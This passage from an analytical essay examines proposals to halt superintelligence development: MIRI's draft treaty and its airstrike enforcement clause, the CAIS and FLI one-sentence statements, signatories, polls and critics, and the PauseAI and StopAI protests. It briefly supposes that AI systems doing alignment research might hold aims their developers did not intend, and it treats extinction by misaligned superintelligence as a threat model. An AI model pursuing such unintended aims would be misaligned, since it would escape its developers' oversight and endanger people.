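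The last point seems right, because a theory about the aims that AI systems acquire should imply something about next year's systems. MIRI's confidence would be easier to share if its staff had a record of making such predictions accurately, but its critics describe a poor one. According to one of them, Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program and dismissed the neural networks that produced today's AI. He could be wrong about how AI would be built and still be right about where it will lead, but the error is a reason to trust his judgement less.

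Scher and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The lower figure makes the argument easier to accept but also weakens the case for a halt. Someone who believes in a 10% risk thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without a halt, and so has to compare MIRI's treaty with less drastic measures and consider the treaty's own dangers.

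At still lower estimates, the argument depends on how people weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter who put the risk at about 1% wrote that at this level almost everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged. Someone replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and that this was enough to justify decades of safety research.

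MIRI argues against waiting until the danger is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities, and a government that waits for a clear sign may get it too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, officials also have to control every computer that could run a copy. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and states may start to hide data centres. Scher and colleagues focused their draft treaty on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence when people merely ran them. A government that adopted the treaty later would have to check whether this was still true and, if not, would need much more intrusive controls.

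The halt has to be worldwide because, if MIRI is right, a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would need a couple of years. Both estimates are of the time needed to reach the present frontier. Nobody knows how much longer rivals would need to build superintelligence after that.

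The length of the halt is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades, though they allow that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They plan for a long halt because they do not know how difficult alignment is, and because a government can end a long halt early more easily than it can extend a short one. AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might succeed if the companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because the early systems might not be good enough at the research, or might have aims that their developers did not intend.

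Some people who respect MIRI are more hopeful than it is that human researchers can solve alignment. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought this might take ten years or less, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and compared the field to physics just before relativity. Someone defending MIRI's approach in a separate exchange about its credibility was comfortable assuming that no solution would come in time, but said that without that assumption they would be much less keen on government intervention. The case for a halt therefore depends on a forecast, disputed by many researchers, that alignment won't be solved in time. A sudden breakthrough would damage MIRI's reputation more than the draft treaty, since governments could respond by lifting the restrictions.

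A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. In the discussion of the TIME article, another commenter argued that if only superintelligent AI could defeat ageing, a thirty-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion preventable deaths. The lower number is roughly how many people would die worldwide in thirty years at the present rate, so the estimate assumes that without a ban, AI would end almost all death almost at once. Very few people expect that. A more modest version of the objection is reasonable, and the drafters accept it by listing the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their plan.

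### Airstrikes and the risk of war

The most controversial passage in the TIME article was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that states should fear a violation of the moratorium more than an armed conflict, and should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

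Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his own proposals were likely to cause. Others accused him of calling for violence. His defenders answered that he had described how states should enforce an international agreement, as they might enforce one on nuclear or biological weapons, and had not encouraged individuals to attack data centres.

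Yudkowsky clarified on Twitter that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons, either against a country that refused to sign or against a data centre. He wrote that he would have said so clearly if he had meant that, because vagueness about nuclear weapons is dangerous. In his example, Russia builds a forbidden cluster and threatens to answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. He thought the worst situation would be if Russia expected the other countries to back down and they did not. He wanted them to make their resolve plain beforehand so that nobody would miscalculate.

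This answers the claim that he wanted to start a nuclear war, but it does not remove the risk of one, which he had openly accepted. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on his estimate of the danger from AI. Most people would accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid near-certain extinction, but far fewer would accept it if extinction were only a remote possibility.

His critics were also right that he went beyond normal treaty enforcement, since he wanted to use force against countries that had never signed. A commenter on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorised this unless the other country attacked first. The commenter added that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was not a precedent, because it was illegal, even if Israel had been right to carry it out.

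The draft treaty of 2025 keeps the threat of force but sets conditions on its use. Under Article XII, a state may act when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that has not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a facility, if the action is necessary and proportionate. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

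The drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as legal support, although that article refers to an armed attack that has already occurred. Their practical examples are stronger. They include the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The drafters also discuss North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and admit that the consequences were not enough to stop it.

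Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI argues that such a treaty would make war less likely, because states that understood the danger might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty, and the treaty would give them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. This is plausible for governments that already share MIRI's fears. A government that does not share them has no reason to see a strike on its data centres as defensive, and if it has not joined the treaty, it has not promised not to retaliate.

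### Who would control the halt

Someone would have to enforce a worldwide ban, and some opponents fear the enforcer more than the technology. The commenter who put the risk of ruin at 1% warned of "GPU imperialism". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of AI hardware and the power to monitor researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

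Their main reply is that the alternative would be worse. On the current path, they write, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. If it obeyed them, those people might hold power that nobody could ever challenge. This is a good answer to people who think companies will solve alignment, but it fits less well with MIRI's own view that a superintelligence built by current methods would obey no one. On that view, the choice is between a risk of tyranny and a very high probability of extinction, so MIRI's case for accepting the tyranny risk again depends on its estimate of the danger.

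The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would appoint the head of the technical body that ran the inspections, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The two could amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The drafters chose this because no agreement could work without both countries and because a small council can act quickly. They leave open which other states might join the council.

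Requiring unanimity also weakens enforcement. The Council has to agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had misused force. The two countries would have to rely mainly on their own intelligence services to check on each other, which the treaty explicitly allows and forbids members to obstruct.

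Any country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters know of no earlier treaty with such strict withdrawal terms, but they think the terms are necessary because one departure could restart the race.

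MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It describes a gradual path on which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start counting their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits on training while jointly testing inspection methods. The early steps would provide much of an off switch and would be useful even if the two countries never reached the last one.

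### When development could start again

Under MIRI's 2024 objective, the halt would last until human understanding and security were good enough. MIRI does not want a permanent ban. It said in January 2024 that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and repeated the point in May.

The draft treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers might need to show several years of success at solving the problems they set themselves, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need strong protection against misuse, and a single project under worldwide monitoring might then build superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters propose no test for whether these conditions have been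 met. Since the Council decides unanimously, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force for as long as it remained unconvinced.

Soares has worried about the other side of this problem, that officials might wrongly conclude it was safe to continue. He proposed that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and instead work on improving human intelligence or on whole-brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. He thought the risks would be far lower and it would be much easier to tell whether the work had succeeded.

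He and Yudkowsky go further than MIRI's official position. They believe that people should not try to align a superintelligence at their present level of intelligence, and should leave the problem to humans with enhanced intelligence. Their colleagues vary in how much hope they have for ordinary researchers, and the treaty does not make enhancement a condition for a restart. The treaty could even hinder enhancement, because Scher and colleagues include connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, among the fields that governments might have to restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Anyone who wanted to emulate a brain would probably need such a map.

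## Two short statements: extinction risk in 2023, a superintelligence ban in 2025

Two of the movement's best-known documents are one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement about extinction in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published one about superintelligence in October 2025. Neither organisation attached a plan, and people with very different plans signed. The statements give readers far less to object to than MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles. Someone who shares the treaty's aim can still object to its chip limit, inspections or ban on research.

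### What a short statement is for

The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both wanted to create common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It was meant to show everyone how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute gave almost the same reason for its 2025 statement, but its signatories would show their opposition to "a rush to superintelligence".

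Suppose, for example, that ten researchers at a company all privately fear that AI could cause extinction, and each would say so publicly if at least three colleagues already had. Nobody speaks, and each can reasonably take the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. An anonymous survey would show them that the fear was common, but not which colleagues would say so publicly. If someone quietly collects all ten signatures and publishes them together, nobody has to go first.

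The organisers of the 2025 statement worked in much the same way. One of them circulated the text in secret for months before the launch. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, that organiser's post on the online forum LessWrong, urges employees of AI labs to sign if they agree, because each new signature makes things easier for coworkers who have already signed.

The method depends on a short text. If a document makes five claims and 80% of its intended signatories accept each one, only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) would accept the whole document, assuming their opinions on the five are independent. In practice people who accept one such claim tend to accept the others, so the loss would be smaller, but every added claim still loses some signatures. A commenter on *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, another LessWrong post, recalled that CAIS had spent quite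 a while revising its sentence with others and had compromised to get it. Another commenter compared this to how scientific bodies write position statements, redrafting until no signatory has a major objection. The disadvantage is that a signature on the final text shows very little about what the signatory wants anyone to do.

### The extinction sentence of May 2023

People who signed the CAIS statement agreed to a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a level with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

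CAIS gave no probability of extinction, did not explain how AI might cause it, and proposed no law, deadline or limit on training. To sign in good faith, a person had to believe that the risk was real and deserved a serious international effort, but they could favor research, regulation, a pause or the safety team at their own company. Yudkowsky's argument for a halt depends on a substantial probability of extinction and on humanity getting no second chance. One reader complained at the time that CAIS had not even asked signatories to accept either premise.

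Even this commitment went further than at least one signatory intended. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, wrote on his blog soon afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". That is understandable, since most people do not expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone. But if signatories could overlook the most important word in a 22-word sentence, the common knowledge that CAIS created was less exact than the wording implies.

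When Roose (2023) reported the statement for the New York Times in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Hinton and Bengio were first on the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose opened with the odd fact that these industry leaders were warning the public about a technology they were building themselves.

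The chief executives who signed the extinction statement went on building advanced AI, and nothing in the text obliged them to stop. Someone who thinks advanced AI is coming anyway can sincerely believe that a careful company reduces the risk. Still, it is telling that no major lab had agreed two months earlier to FLI's proposed pause, which would have interrupted its business. The extinction statement required nothing immediate of a company. It did make it harder for its chief executive to dismiss the danger later as science fiction, which may be the most such a statement can achieve.

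Several people who had criticised the pause letter signed the shorter CAIS statement, including Altman, Bill Gates and Scott Aaronson. Bengio, Stuart Russell and other supporters of the letter also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a serving US congressman, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI. It published only the names of people it considered sufficiently notable, and some supporters complained about the delay. CAIS noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng did not sign either, and both considered talk of extinction a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. A list of supporters cannot show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out everyone who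 declined.

At least two of MIRI's staff, Yudkowsky and Soares, signed the CAIS statement. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because FLI asked for too little. CAIS asked for less, but he probably signed because it proposed no remedy at all. Signing the pause letter might have suggested that six months would go some way towards solving the problem, and nobody could infer that from the CAIS statement. CAIS also focused on extinction, whereas FLI had mixed it with propaganda and lost jobs.

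MIRI later treated the statement as evidence that public debate had changed. In the January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon listed the statement among the surprises of 2023 that had made an international halt seem less hopeless. By then he had submitted his own *Written statement* (2023), dated 29 November, to the US Senate for a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

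The CAIS statement is good evidence that officials and executives could now discuss extinction without embarrassment, but poor evidence that they supported a halt. Three of the most prominent signatories ran the companies that MIRI most wanted governments to stop, and they could agree with the statement while opposing everything MIRI asked for.

Zvi Mowshowitz later concluded that the pause letter had weakened the CAIS statement. He had declined to sign the letter in 2023 but was glad it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written after the launch of FLI's second statement, he called this reaction a mistake. He wrote that opponents had for years used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, claiming that all such people had wanted a pause. He also thought many people's views on AI risk had worsened since 2023, and that it would be interesting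 to ask the CAIS statement's original signatories to reaffirm it.

### What FLI asked for in 2025

In FLI's second statement, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They do not want governments to lift it before scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead.

To meet the first condition, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not merely that someone has discovered a safe method, so they would also need some confidence in the people using that method. FLI did not explain which scientists count, how broad their agreement has to be, or whose public must consent. The last omission matters a great deal because a single country could build a technology that affects all the others.

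The ban has no end date, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium than to FLI's own 2023 letter, under which training would probably have restarted after six months. But it applies only to superintelligence, and FLI set no limit on computation to mark where that begins. A company could continue to train larger models and argue that none of them was close to superintelligence.

FLI also published two definitions of superintelligence. The statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". (FLI's website dates the release to March 2026, though the launch was five months earlier.) The second definition is much easier to meet. A system that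 beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks by a small margin would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition fairly well but is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". According to Hardin, the signatories wanted to direct AI development towards controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, not to slow it.

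Mowshowitz read the statement as narrower than the pause letter but more prescriptive than the CAIS sentence. He took it to mean that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. He added that the loudest objectors often thought superintelligence was many years away. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years.

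### The signatories and the poll

FLI recruited more widely than CAIS had. Its American signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were the best-known AI scientists to sign. The rapper will.i.am and Prince Harry attracted much of the press attention, including the headline photographs in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

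In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A list that includes both Bannon and Rice makes it hard to dismiss superintelligence as a concern without mainstream support, as critics often had. The second condition concerns public consent, and on that question a clergyman's or an actor's opinion counts as much as anyone's, though their signatures add nothing to the technical case.

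The number of signatures grew quickly. Early coverage on 22 October, including The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, reported more than 2,000, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 that evening. Mowshowitz found 32,214 at the time of his article, and the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. By 26 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. This is more than twice the pause letter's total, though most people evidently signed in the first few weeks.

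Some of the new supporters had deliberately avoided earlier appeals to pause AI, including two donors who had helped fund research on AI risk. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, one of the two explains why they signed this time. They believed that any good future requires avoiding the existential risk from superintelligence, as well as slowing and reversing global warming.

FLI released an American opinion poll with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI used the results to argue that its second condition was far from met.

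The press release doesn't include the sample size or the wording of the questions. The wording could make a large difference because few Americans in 2025 had a settled opinion about superintelligence, so many respondents probably relied on the description in the question. The Center for AI Safety summarised the result as about two in three adults opposing superintelligence "at least until" it is proven safe and controllable. The 64% may therefore include both people who would accept it under those conditions and people who never want it.

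Tegmark, FLI's president, overstated the poll's findings when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% must include people with no opinion, if the poll allowed that answer, and may include some who would accept a race under regulation. The 64% is better evidence for his case, and strong enough if the questions were fair. CAIS had also paired its statement with a poll, in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Neither result shows how much people care about the issue compared with others, such as the cost of housing.

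In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark distinguished people who want to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they think someone will build it anyway, from people who do not want a race at all. He noted that people in both groups, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, had signed the CAIS statement, and that the 2025 statement conveniently separated the two groups.

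Tegmark's division is too simple for some of the people it was meant to describe. In the discussion of the LessWrong copy of his post, one commenter objected that a person can seek global coordination, prepare for a world in which it fails, and still think that a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. Someone who apparently worked at OpenAI disagreed with the statement and would not sign it, but encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign and did not expect them to suffer professionally. FLI's statement does not address who should stop first, so a person could consistently sign its call for a general prohibition while working for a company that intends to continue until there is one.

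### Why Soares signed

Soares signed the statement although, according to Mowshowitz, he would have written it differently. He wanted to avoid the "narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels over minor distinctions between people who are close to each other.

Soares had fairly significant differences with FLI. FLI let signatories add an explanation of up to 600 characters next to their names, and *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* reproduces the one from "Nate", evidently Soares, who calls the race to superintelligence suicidal and then questions both of FLI's conditions.

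He did not think scientific consensus would be enough. He wrote that agreement among alchemists in the year 1100 would not have guaranteed a potion of immortality, and that the science of making a superintelligence beneficial is nowhere near mature. Experts in an immature field can all agree and still be wrong. MIRI's draft treaty might require alignment researchers to show a record of several years' success, which would be harder to produce by mistake than a consensus.

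Soares was also uneasy about the second condition. He opposed giving the public a veto over progress in general, and he thought time pressure might require leaders who understood the situation to act boldly without public support. He did not say what they might do. But he believed the public was right to object to this particular race and to be wary when technologists agreed among themselves.

He could sign anyway because FLI had worded the statement so that the prohibition is not to end *before* there is scientific consensus and public support. This leaves open whether it should end then, so someone who wants a much longer ban can accept the text. Another signatory quoted in the post, Tsvi, hesitated because the statement sounded to him as if superhuman AI would be acceptable with some consensus and public support. He considered it too dangerous even in many of those cases, but he "technically"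 agreed with the wording.

Soares signed a request weaker than his own, as he apparently also did with the pause letter. Neither post mentions whether Yudkowsky or other colleagues joined him. His signature does not make the statement MIRI's position, and he used his 600 characters to make clear that it was not his full view.

The same device helped people with very different objections. The post suggests wording for libertarians who dislike asking the public's permission, for people who think that never building superintelligence would be an immense tragedy, and for those who put the risk at only 10–25%. The signatures are therefore more informative to anyone who reads the comments, but most readers will see only the total.

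### Dean Ball's objection and the replies

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who had worked in the Trump White House earlier in 2025, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Mowshowitz reproduces or summarises much of the argument that followed on the social network X.

Ball mainly objected that FLI had asked for a result without saying what achieving it would require. He thought that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. He said any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although Krishnan did not expect even AGI to arrive soon.

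Scott Alexander defended vague statements of this kind, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about a problem and can then work out specific plans. He also disputed Ball's assumptions about what form a ban would take, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz argued that if the only choices are a global authority and building superintelligence as soon as anyone can, the second would also be unpleasant to sign, and that Ball had not offered a third.

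Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour. He wrote that people rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubted that the difficulty of implementation was relevant to the principle.

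A country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, so campaigners could begin with a rough law in one place and improve it. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as FLI's signatories fear, a ban that covers all but one country may protect nobody. Tegmark is right that people can support a goal before they know how to reach it, but Ball is right that this goal has unusually few acceptable means, and signatories who would reject all of them do not really support it.

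MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, is a useful test of Ball's prediction because it is a serious attempt at a version that would work. Much of it would indeed be unpleasant to sign, including the monitoring of researchers and the threat of airstrikes. The American and Chinese vetoes would place some check on the central authority, but they would protect those two powers much better than anyone else.

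Another participant argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that Ball had imagined a needlessly centralised way of achieving safety. Governments can do this for most technologies because most accidents stay local. The argument works for superintelligence only if national laws, backed by mutual inspection, could prevent every dangerous project in the world.

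Ball's second objection was to the conditions. He said he would have remained silent if FLI had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever", and he accepted that such a declaration resembled the movement to abolish slavery. He worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he did not understand how existing research could continue under that condition.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He supposed FLI had added the conditions as a compromise, to make the statement more attractive to people like Ball. Mowshowitz expected most readers to take them that way too, and doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. Kokotajlo considered the statement basically common sense, but agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. He also remembered people at OpenAI saying that the company had to sell the public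 on AGI, or the public would get angry and not let them build it. If his memory is accurate, some people in the industry regarded the need for public consent as a real obstacle well before FLI made it a condition.

Ball's phrase is stronger than FLI's text, which mentions scientific consensus but not proof. The participants disagreed about whether proof was possible. One thought developers could prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz did not think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and expected people to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most dangerous things.

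The objection still raises a real difficulty, because scientists might need to experiment on systems close to superintelligence before they could agree that it will be safe, and a strict ban might forbid those experiments. A conditional ban would then become permanent by accident. FLI did not address this problem, but MIRI's drafters partly did, with their exemption for some safety tests and their idea of a single monitored project.

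A reader of Mowshowitz's article went further than Ball and asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions. The reader wrote that fire, the printing press, cars, television and mobile phones had all caused moral panics, so the statement looked like an excuse to suppress visible AI indefinitely, until a secret military project or a Chinese one made the ban pointless. But the history is more mixed. Many people worried about television and phones, but far more bought them, which is a fair sign of public support. Governments also require expert approval before a company can sell a new medicine or start a nuclear reactor. The fear that open projects would stop while secret ones continued is more serious, and it can't be resolved in a one-sentence statement.

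Ball preferred practical work that improves the outcome a little at a time. Mowshowitz supported such work but did not expect it to be enough, and he saw no reason it should stop people from publicly opposing a race to superintelligence. Ball offered to discuss the matter live with Tegmark.

### Whether the ban should start at human-level AI

Some signatories thought that FLI had asked for too little. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article, wanted a prohibition on AGI as well as on superintelligence. This person argued that no one can identify work that is likely to produce AGI but certain not to produce superintelligence. They said that someone who owned a machine that was as capable as a human and never needed sleep could make it superhuman by adding hardware, either to speed up its thinking or to run more copies of it.

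The commenter also claimed that narrow AI has always been superhuman by the time it reaches human level. That is an exaggeration, since chess programs took decades to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion. The argument about hardware is better. A thousand fast copies of a competent engineer might not meet FLI's definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming the best human at every cognitive task, but they could do a lot of research on how to build a system that does.

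Another commenter replied that they wanted a ban on AGI too, but that FLI meant the statement to establish common knowledge that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad. There was probably not yet enough agreement that this meant stopping work on AGI, so asking for that would not have been very useful.

The reply explains FLI's choice but does not solve the practical problem. Mowshowitz's assurance to sceptics that a reasonable ban would barely affect them for years assumes that somebody will recognise the dangerous step before a company takes it. Ball's opposing worry about research involves the same difficulty. If nobody can tell where the development of superintelligence begins, a government must either restrict a large amount of ordinary AI research or risk acting too late. MIRI's drafters chose the cautious option, with a limit on training that many existing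 models had already passed.

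## Protest and lobbying groups: PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI

FLI and the Center for AI Safety collected signatures and left the details for later. PauseAI and StopAI protested outside AI companies, and ControlAI lobbied legislators. PauseAI and ControlAI also published proposals for how a pause or ban would work, so readers can examine their demands much more closely than they could a one-sentence statement.

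### What PauseAI wants to pause

Within a year of Joep Meindertsma's first protest in Brussels, PauseAI's volunteers were demonstrating in thirteen countries. Its national chapters share a proposal that the movement revises from time to time. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI had used the same reference point in its letter without defining it. PauseAI specified that the pause would cover any general-purpose system with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as a program that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

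Four months later PauseAI (2025) replaced the last criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the level hardly changed, but inspectors could now check it. The pause would also cover smaller training runs as better algorithms allowed them to reach that score, whereas a limit on computation would have to be lowered to include them. But nobody knows a model's score before it is trained, and a developer who wanted to stay under the limit could easily forecast a low one.

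PauseAI would also regulate much smaller models than MIRI's draft treaty would. It wants an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve new training runs above a certain size, and suggests a billion parameters as an example. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of text. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^20 operations (FLOP), some 80 times less than the level at which monitoring begins in the draft treaty. PauseAI is more lenient about the largest runs, since the treaty would ban most runs from 10^24 FLOP. If the threshold were a billion parameters, the agency would have to process applications from many university groups and small companies whose models almost nobody considers dangerous.

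The agency would also approve each model's release, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. PauseAI warns against relying fully on such tests and wants oversight during training. To find forbidden training runs, it suggests tracking GPUs, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. MIRI's drafters later chose much the same methods.

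Developers could resume only when they knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI says that the systems' safety must be "guaranteed", a stricter standard than the scientific consensus in FLI's 2025 statement, but it does not explain what would count as a guarantee. It accepts that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train these systems. PauseAI added the word "temporary" to its headline demand in February 2025, but the pause would end only if the research succeeded, so it could last as long as MIRI's halt.

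PauseAI also expects that a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even limiting improvements in computer hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed banning the publication of such research in their book, which came out eleven months after the October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal. PauseAI presents these measures as long-term considerations, whereas MIRI's draft treaty restricted research from the start.

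### How PauseAI would get a treaty

In 2024 PauseAI wanted all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty, which leaders would negotiate at a summit like the one at Bletchley Park. By February 2025 three such summits had produced nothing legally binding. PauseAI had lost patience with ordinary diplomacy and now called for a new way of making treaties that would be fast, involve both the United States and China, and prevent any single country from blocking the result.

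The last two requirements conflict. If the treaty cannot work without the United States and China, either can stop it by staying out, whatever the negotiating rules are. MIRI's draft treaty gives both countries formal vetoes, which is less fair to other countries but makes explicit the power these two already have to prevent a treaty.

PauseAI also says that individual countries should pause immediately, especially the United States, or California by itself, because nearly all the leading companies are there. It does not expect any country to maintain a pause for long while its rivals continue.

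PauseAI US shares the demand for a treaty but seems more relaxed about its form. In *Pause World*, Elmore, the group's director, writes that the treaty and the pause could take many forms. She would like a body such as the United Nations to oversee them, since people in many countries would then have a say in how much AI to build. But she thinks even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent more of the world's people than the present race, and that other countries could join later. This order of events is close to the one in MIRI's draft, and easier to imagine than a process that needs every government's support from the start.

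### StopAI and the hunger strikes

StopAI is a separate protest group in San Francisco. Its press release for a demonstration outside OpenAI's office on 25 July 2025 names Guido Reichstadter, Derek Allen and Sam Kirchner as co-founders. The group promised a peaceful two-hour protest under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" (Stop AI, 2025). It objects to companies building smarter-than-human AI, which it equates with AGI. FLI's 2025 statement, by contrast, does not cover AGI.

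In early September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He counted the days on a blackboard. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and work to repair the harm they had already done. He wanted people to act as if the emergency were real.

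Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London, in support of Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet, who also had a background in AI, travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. Trazzi told Dazed that he was hungry and that climbing stairs tired him, but that public support had given him energy.

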